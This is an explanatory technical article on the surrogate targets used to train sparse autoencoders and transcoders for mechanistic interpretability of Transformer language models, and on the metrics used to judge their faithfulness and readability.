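# Surrogate training targets for interpretable bottleneck components in Transformer models

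## Bottleneck components and why they need a substitute target

A Transformer is a type of neural network that underlies nearly all current language models. Training it to predict text produces a very large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation those numbers carry out. One of their main tools is the bottleneck component, a module placed inside or beside the trained model that forces information through a small, sparse or verbal code that people can inspect. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), takes a vector of numbers from the middle of the model and rebuilds it from a few dozen active units, each of which ideally has a meaning that a person can put into words.

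A bottleneck component learns its code by optimizing a score, but no known formula measures whether an explanation is true and readable. Researchers therefore train it on a surrogate target, which is a quantity they can compute, such as how closely the component reconstructs the original vector. The choice of target strongly affects what the component learns.

### From text to next-token probabilities

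A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector. The vector's length is the model's width, which is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that each add to it, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream.

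Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted mix of what it reads from their streams, and adds the result to the stream of the current token. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units in the middle are the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

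$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}};\ \text{stream so far}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes for a given text, while its weights stay the same for every text. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into a probability for every possible next token by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

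### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking at what activates a single neuron sometimes reveals its function, but often the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way because its coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would produce a model with identical behaviour.

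The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and the nonlinearity filters out the faint signals. Wide layers have far more room for superposition, since the number of almost perpendicular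 directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, except when both are on and cancel. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, they cancel in one of every 10,000 inputs on average, and the ReLU readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are, so whether $h$ can be said to contain a feature depends partly on how it is read.

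Superposition is a hypothesis about real language models, and neurons can be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perfectly separate features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. The remedy is similar in either case, which is to look for directions in activation space instead of expecting each neuron to be a unit of meaning.

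### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE searches for those directions by learning to write each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In the version that Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, use, an encoder computes the code $f$ from the activation vector $a$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

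$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e\, a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = D^{\top} f + b_d$$

Each feature has one row of $W_e$, the input pattern that activates it, and one row of $D$, the direction it adds to the output. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input.

The bottleneck in these components is the number of features active at once, not the length of the code, which is usually much longer than the vector it encodes. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in their main run and 131,072 in their largest. One of the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had about 26,000 working features, of which about 69 were active on an average token. Recovering a long code from a short vector is possible only because the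 code is sparse, and even then the exact problem is computationally hard. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple one-pass encoder partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model's own layers, which have no such algorithm, could never use.

When the method works, its features are much easier to interpret than individual neurons. One feature, for example, responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron whose activity most closely tracks this feature responds to a mix of non-English languages.

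### An objective for something that nobody can score

A researcher wants a component to be readable and to show how the original model really computes its result. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure an SAE's success and reported that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They tried measuring the total information in the code plus the leftover error, but this did not track how interpretable the features looked. So they inspected features by eye, counted how often features fired, watched the reconstruction error, and worked with toy models where they knew the answer.

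Training on a substitute target is normal in machine learning. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) notes that engineers optimise performance on the training data although they want good performance on new data. A held-out test set can measure the difference, but interpretability researchers have no equivalent set of correct explanations, except for toy networks built to a known design.

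The usual compromise has a general form, which Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, state for any simple model $g$ that must match a complex one $h$:

$$\min_{g}\ L(g, h) + \lambda R(g)$$

Here $L$ is the mismatch to the target, $R$ is the complexity of the simple model or its code, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much mismatch to accept in exchange for a simpler code. For a standard SAE, $L$ is the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$, and $R$ is the sum of the feature activations (the L1 penalty). Penalising the number of active features would be preferable, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the SAE can reconstruct the vector almost perfectly, but through a dense, unreadable code. A large $\lambda$ leaves few features active and makes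 the reconstruction poor. Some methods replace the penalty with a hard limit on size.

The formula uses low mismatch as a proxy for truth and low complexity as a proxy for readability, but a component can do well on both and explain nothing about how the model works. Braun and colleagues observe that a large enough dictionary could devote one entry to each datapoint. It would then be a lookup table that rebuilds every activation exactly with a single active unit. Their main complaint is that the mismatch term, squared error, counts a deviation equally in every direction, while later layers may depend heavily on some directions and barely at all on others. In their view, SAEs trained this way therefore "focus on the wrong goal".

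There is also a problem that no amount of training data removes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found emotional responses in a dead fish, treats any explanation $e$ as a device for answering questions $q$ about a system $\mathfrak{C}$, and defines its error as

$$L_{\mu}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

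that is, the average discrepancy $D$ between the system's real answer and the answer $S_e(q)$ that the explanation supplies, over some chosen distribution $\mu$ of questions. Picking a surrogate target amounts to picking $\mu$. A component trained to rebuild activations faces one question over and over: which vector occurs at this point on ordinary text? If two incompatible accounts answer that equally well, training has no basis for preferring the right one. The paper recommends narrowing the class of admissible explanations, which a sparsity penalty does in a crude way, or asking richer questions, above all about what happens when somebody changes an internal value by hand.

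### Three measures of mismatch

Mean squared error applies to activations. If the true activation vector is (2, 0, 1) and the component returns (1.8, 0.1, 1), the squared differences add up to 0.05, so the mean squared error is about 0.017.

The other two measures apply to predictions. Suppose the original model gives three candidate next tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and inserting the component changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next in the text. This loss rises from 0.357 to 0.511 if that token is A, but falls from 1.609 to 1.204 if it is B. When the token is B, the altered model predicts the text better than the original because it departs from the original's predictions.

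KL divergence ignores the text and compares the two distributions directly:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.027$$

It is zero only when the distributions agree. It also equals the average rise in cross-entropy if the next token followed the original model's probabilities. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value slightly, to 0.029.

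The choice of loss affects how readable the learned units are. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a toy calculation in which one neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common situations are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average cross-entropy of about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7, so training favors the less readable neuron. They concluded that training a language model to be sparse is not enough to produce clean neurons, and they attached a separate component afterwards, trained with squared error, which need not favor such neurons. The same arithmetic may apply to very sparse components trained on output probabilities.

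### Other things called surrogates

In machine learning, "surrogate" more often refers to a model than to a target. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one so that people can study it instead. The practice goes back to the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree. The network first relabels its training examples. TREPAN then grows the tree from the root, always expanding the node that could most increase the tree's agreement with the network. It can generate any number of new examples for that node and use the network to label them. In their experiments, they stopped growing the tree at 15 internal nodes at most. They wrote that comprehensibility is "problematic to measure" and used tree size as a surrogate measure.

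On a heart-disease data set, the extracted tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. It was correct on 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a conventional tree trained directly on the data, so imitating the network worked better than learning from the labels. But agreement with the network is a different measure from accuracy. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree matched the true labels (87.6%) more often than it matched the network (85.7%). *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports the opposite case, in which a linear model closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs but predicted the actual costs poorly.

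Rich Caruana and his collaborators later used imitation for a different purpose, compressing large collections of models into single small ones that took less compute to run. Hinton and colleagues generalised the method under the name distillation. The small model, called the student, learns from the full set of probabilities produced by the larger teacher, which carry more information than the labels alone. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one's errors fell to 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a correction to one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had conveyed what a 3 looks like. But a distilled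 network is no easier to read than any other network of its size, so readability has to come from restricting the model's form, for example to a short tree or a sparse code.

*NeuroRule* (2026) continues the work on readable imitations by evolving sets of rules and scoring them against a network's predictions instead of the original labels. This approach still faces an objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who, as Vidal and Ferry recount, warned that an approximate imitation adds its own opacity and error. Exact agreement on every possible input would meet the objection, but it is rarely practical. Even deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees is NP-hard. SAEs and transcoders have the same problem because they are also approximate imitations, though they imitate a vector or a layer, while TREPAN imitated a whole network.

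Security researchers use "surrogate" in another sense. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes *surrogate-model attacks*, in which an attacker trains a substitute on a closed model's answers and then probes the substitute. Interpretability researchers sometimes study an existing open model in place of a closed one. To avoid confusion, we can call the quantity in the loss a surrogate target, the simple copy an imitation model, and the open model a stand-in.

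The main surrogate targets for bottleneck components differ in what they ask the component to match, and each leaves a different question open.

| Surrogate target | Typical mismatch measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one point in the model | Squared error | Whether later layers use what the component preserves |
| The output of a layer, given its input | Squared error | Whether the component computes that output in the same way |
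| The original model's output probabilities | KL divergence | Whether the result arises by the same internal route |
| A different model's predictions | Cross-entropy or KL divergence | Whether the two models work alike |
| True labels | Cross-entropy | Whether the component shares the original model's mistakes |
| Answers about the model's behaviour | Accuracy or likelihood of the answers | Whether the words describe the computation |

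## Measuring faithfulness and interpretability

Most comparisons between finished components use scores on quantities that the components were not trained on. Faithfulness measures can be roughly ranked by strength. The weakest compare activations at a single point in the model, and the strongest compare how the original and its replacement respond when someone changes an internal value. Interpretability is harder to grade. In the usual tests, a language model predicts when a feature will be active, and the result depends heavily on which examples the tester picks.

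### Reconstruction error

Raw squared error depends on how large the activations happen to be. Dividing it by the variance of the activations gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \mathbb{E}[a]\|^2}$$

A component that always returns the average activation has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1, and a perfect one has an FVU of 0. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU.

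A low FVU does not show that a component has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active in each sample. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet one of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost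 all of them the most frequent ones.

### Agreement in predictions

The next test inserts the component into the model and measures how much worse the model predicts real text, as an increase in cross-entropy loss. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, divide this increase by the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. Zeroing does so much damage that the ratio can be small even for a poor component. If the loss rose from 3.0 to 3.3 with the component and to 9.0 with zeros, the ratio would be only 5%, but the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token would fall by about 26%.

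Cross-entropy also lets changes that happen to improve predictions offset changes that worsen them, whereas KL divergence does not. A cruder alternative is top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which both models rank the same token first. It ignores confidence. If the probability of the original model's top token drops from 99% to 51%, the models still agree, but a drop from 51% to 49% may count as a failure.

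*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model and got 50% top-1 agreement with the original. It tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not describe ordinary text. The figure is also not comparable with results for a single replaced layer, because errors compound when each component receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier ones.

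Agreement with a model's outputs is also different from capturing what makes the model accurate. *Faithful to What?* compares three predictors on each data set: a neural network $f$, a linear baseline fitted to the true values, and a linear surrogate $g$ fitted to the network's predictions. Its linearity score is the explained variance of the surrogate as a copy of the network:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

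The score was about zero on an artificial curve, $y = x \sin x$ plus noise, as it should be for a function that no straight line fits. It was 0.92 on medical insurance costs, but the surrogate explained only 67% of the variance in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for the baseline.

The network's advantage over the baseline must come from its nonlinear part, which a linear surrogate cannot reproduce. The surrogate probably did worse than the baseline, which is also linear, because it copied network errors that are linear in the inputs, such as a constant overestimate. If both are least-squares fits on the same data, this is the only possible explanation, and the 11-point gap between them would account for most of the 13 points of variance that the network left unexplained.

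In another experiment, the network learned to predict California house prices from data in the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate copied the network about equally well in that range and in the richest tenth ($\lambda \approx 0.65$ in both). In the middle range, the surrogate's root-mean-square error on the true prices was 0.72, against 0.52 for the network. In the richest tenth, it was 0.84 against 0.93, so the surrogate was more accurate there. These differences are not a flaw in a surrogate meant to explain the network, including its mistakes, but they are a problem for anyone who treats a faithful copy as an account of the data.

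### Later activations and derivatives

A stricter test than comparing predictions is to run the original and replacement models on the same text and measure the error in the residual stream at each layer after the component. This detects replacement models that reach the right output through different intermediate states. But two models can have the same intermediate states on ordinary text and still compute them differently.

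Suppose that two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the available text. The functions $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ then agree on every example. They differ in their Jacobians. The Jacobian of a function is the table of its slopes: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. Here $J_f = (1, 0)$ and $J_g = (0, 1)$. One natural measure of disagreement is

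$$\frac{\|J_f - J_g\|_F^2}{\|J_f\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In this example it equals 2, although the mean squared error is zero. For a layer of GPT-2 small the full table has 768 × 768 entries at every token, so it is cheaper to compare slopes along a sample of directions. Jacobian agreement can also serve as a training term, which a later section takes up.

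Slopes describe the effects of small changes, but interpretability experiments usually make large ones, such as removing a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares predictions from slopes with the exact result of removing one feature, using SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The median relative error in the predicted change to the later features was 0.739. Much of this error came from inactive features switching on, which a calculation restricted to active features cannot predict. Recomputing which features would be active after the change reduced the error to 0.121.

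### Agreement under interventions

The strongest tests change an internal value in both models and compare the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of why this is necessary. A model copies a binary input $X$ into two internal units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only $A$ or only $B$ predicts every output correctly, and a preference for short explanations rules out the correct one, which includes both. If $B$ is forced on when $X = 0$, the model outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only $A$ predicts 0. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

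Ameisen and colleagues needed such tests because they study a "local replacement model" built for a single prompt. It adds back each layer's reconstruction error as a constant and keeps the attention weights and normalization factors fixed. It reproduces the original model's output exactly, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two models share the same mechanisms. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably over further layers, and the direction of the effects was slightly less accurate for larger dictionaries.

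The results were better on a coarser test, which checked whether the diagrams correctly rank the influence of one feature on another. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Some agreement is automatic in experiments of this kind, because with attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next will almost certainly match the prediction. The informative part is therefore the indirect effects on later features.

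### Replacement and completeness scores

An attribution graph describes one prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the output logits, and each edge gives one node's contribution to another. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph runs through features. Both use the absolute size of each contribution, rescaled so that each node's inputs sum to 1.

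Completeness is the fraction of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the tokens without passing through an error node.

Suppose the output takes 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature takes half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Completeness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.67.

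On one example prompt, a graph built from a cross-layer transcoder (whose features can write to many layers at once) had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built from ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length may explain most of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the replacement scores. Shorter paths are easier to read, but neither score measures whether the original model uses them.

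Scores from different settings are hard to compare. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rise with the length of a conversation, though it is unclear why. The versions on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, count only features that the user has placed in a group, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Because the graphs hold attention fixed, a graph can also score high and still miss the main step. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

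### Sparsity and live features

The simplest proxy for readability is L0, the average number of features active per token. It was 88 for the largest component that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model and 235 for the largest they trained on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. L0 measures how many features a reader must consider, but not whether they are intelligible. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) adds that new SAE designs may get a better L0 simply because they optimize it more directly.

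The number of live features shows how much of the dictionary is in use, but it depends on the text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran an SAE with 131,000 features over 10 million tokens and found that 15% of the features never activated, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. A high count can also hide the splitting of one concept across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

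### Automated scoring

A hundred thousand features are too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models. The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built first records where each feature is active in a large body of text. An explainer model then receives 40 short passages, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a description such as "words for returning or reversing". Finally, a scorer model receives the description and a new mix of passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature.

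In detection, the scorer judges whole passages. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the correct tokens in a passage are marked. A description that names the right token but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. Simulation, an older method, has the scorer predict the activation at every token and correlates these predictions with the real values. It takes much more compute.

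Detection tests often contain equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing scores 0.5. This balance makes descriptions look more precise than they are. For example, a scorer using a description might recognize 90% of activating passages and reject 90% of the rest, for a score of 0.90. If the feature is active in one passage in a thousand, fewer than 1% of the passages the scorer accepts actually activate it.

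The scorer may also succeed without using the description. In the data that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines, the token at the centre of a stored snippet carries 68% of the feature's activation on average, so a scorer that detects this pattern can find the answer without the description. Shuffling the descriptions among features tests for this. One scorer's detection accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504 after shuffling, which shows that it did rely on the descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that long descriptions are another problem, because a feature with several unrelated triggers can score well if the description lists them all.

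Some features have a clear meaning that these tests cannot detect. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the contexts that activate it have little in common apart from what is likely to come next. They therefore propose a separate score for how easily one can describe the effect of switching on a feature.

Sort tests don't require a written description of a feature. In Anthropic's version, a language model sees the strongest examples for two features and then decides which feature a further example belongs to. This can be easy when the features are paired at random, but pairing closely related features tests whether their meanings are distinct. In a companion test, the model sees two nearly identical sentences, only one of which contains a particular concept, and predicts which one activates a given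 feature.

Anthropic's team chose among candidate tests by checking which ones improved as the SAE's training loss improved, assuming that a lower loss means better features. This is a reasonable way to discard noisy tests, but it means that good results on the remaining tests are not independent evidence that the loss is a good target. Transcoders beat the original model's neurons on these tests, though the ranking depends on how one makes the neurons sparse, as the next section explains.

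### Which examples the scorer sees

Most features become less clear-cut as their activity weakens. The Arabic-script feature described earlier is typical, so testing only its strongest activations would make it look more precise than it is over its whole range.

Sampling also affects the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the top examples writes short, specific descriptions that fit those examples but don't fit the rest. Sampling evenly from the whole range can instead produce descriptions too vague to be useful. *DECODE* (2026) uses a now common compromise, dividing the examples into four bands of strength and taking five from each. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) repeatedly took ten passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest and found that the scores varied between draws.

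### Random networks as a baseline

A score is easier to judge next to the one that the same method gives a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. Apply the same method to $B$ copies of the network with randomized weights, and count how many of them score at least as well as the trained network:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

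Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ is the score on random copy $b$. If the trained network scores better than all 100 random copies, $\hat{p}$ is about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that read some property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early Google Transformer, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the output of random layers still explained 38%, although the last layers of the trained model did clearly better. Beating chance means little when the input already contains most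 of the answer. The paper calls its test "a low bar", since an explanation can beat a random network and still be wrong.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Fuzzing scores and reconstruction measures were often similar for the trained and randomized models, especially the larger ones. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell to around chance.

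A random network still passes on much of the structure of its input, so its SAE features may be accurate but describe very little computation. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the standard scores don't detect. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas features in random models respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth.

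Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. In their most successful baseline, each feature's output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This baseline scored 0.88 on detection and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 0.90 and 85% for a normal SAE. It did as well as the normal SAE on a test of causal editing, which swaps feature values to change one fact without changing others.

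This baseline is less random than it sounds, because a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in some learned direction, and the encoder was trained without constraints. With the output directions completely frozen, explained variance fell to 58%, and causal editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on detection. The usual scores can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from one with a fully random part, but they barely reflect how far its features have moved from where they started.

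## Copying activations and layer computations

The simplest surrogate targets are local, meaning that they involve a single point or layer of the original model and the loss does not depend on later layers. An SAE learns to reconstruct an activation vector, while a transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The two can have the same size, sparsity and target vector, so an experiment can isolate the effect of changing the component's input.

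### Two losses that differ in one letter

Let $x$ be the vector entering an MLP and $y$ the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Leaving out the learned offsets, the losses for an SAE on the MLP's output and for a transcoder are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|y - W_d\, s(W_e\, y)\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|y - W_d\, s(W_e\, x)\|^2$$

where $s$ is the step that makes the code sparse. Dunefsky and colleagues used a ReLU for $s$ and added an L1 penalty on the code. Many newer components use TopK, which needs no penalty.

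The SAE's encoder receives $y$, the vector its decoder has to produce, so the SAE only has to find a sparse code for it. The SAE cannot replace the MLP, which still has to run to supply $y$. The transcoder's encoder receives $x$ instead, so training has to find both the directions that the layer writes and the input patterns that cause it to write them. For example, if an MLP writes a direction meaning "a surname comes next" after both "Dr" and "Professor", an SAE can represent this with one feature that detects the direction in the output, but a transcoder has to detect the titles in the input.

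This difference matters most for tracing circuits. With SAEs on both sides of an MLP, an earlier feature affects a later one through thousands of neurons, and the strength of the effect changes from text to text. An experiment might show that a feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature in one sentence, but that doesn't reveal whether English surnames would do the same. Between transcoder features in different layers, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is just

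$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

apart from the rescaling that most models apply to each layer's input. Here $z_i(x)$ is the activity of the earlier feature, $d_i$ the direction it writes, and $e_j$ the input pattern of the later feature. Only the first factor depends on the text.

Replacing $d_i$ with token embeddings shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". In another case, Dunefsky and colleagues inferred from weights and activation levels, without reading any of the text, that a feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. The examples that activated the feature most strongly confirmed this. However, these products describe the transcoder, and they apply to the original model only if the transcoder computes $y$ in a similar way.

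Transcoders had at most a small advantage over SAEs in early comparisons. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features interpretable and 38 features from SAEs trained on the MLP's input. Transcoders also matched or beat SAEs on cross-entropy at equal sparsity in three models, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison on the image-generation model FLUX.1 [schnell], with identical architectures and training for both. Transcoders had a similar or modestly better trade-off between error and sparsity in all six places tested.

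### A language model with known features

None of these experiments could check whether the features were the right ones, because nobody knows the right features of an ordinary model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, got around this by training a language model whose neurons are sparse from the start. It has five layers, a width of 256 and 8,192 neurons in each MLP, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. At every token, each MLP keeps its eight most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. The output is therefore a sum with known parts:

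$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} a_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad |S(x)| = 8$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of active neurons and $a_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is. Each neuron has a key, the input pattern that activates it, and a value $v_i$, the vector it adds to the output.

The neurons are also much easier to interpret than those in ordinary models. They scored 86.6% in a detection test, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 66.7% for one with the same number of neurons. Most of the gain therefore comes from sparsity rather than width. The researchers inspected 20 random neurons and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

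Small groups of neurons are enough to reproduce many predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", setting all but 11 neurons to zero kept about 95% of the original probability of "eat". Of 16 such prompts, 15 reached this level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These groups are not always necessary, though. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" in another prompt, but removing them left about 90% of the word's probability, so other neurons can evidently produce the same prediction.

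Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of the middle MLP. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, exactly like the layer itself. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.010 and the SAE's 0.038. To compare the learned output directions $d_j$ with the true values, the researchers found the closest match for each of the $N$ neurons and averaged the results:

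$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, \cos(v_i, d_j)$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Vectors pointing in uniformly random directions would score about 0.24, so the SAE had learned only a little about the neurons. The transcoder's input patterns matched the true keys less well, at 0.564.

The ranking stayed the same in every variant tested, each with three random seeds. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number at each token. A Matryoshka component is trained so that the first part of its dictionary can also work on its own.

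| Sparsity setting | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder match to true values | SAE match to true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active on average | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

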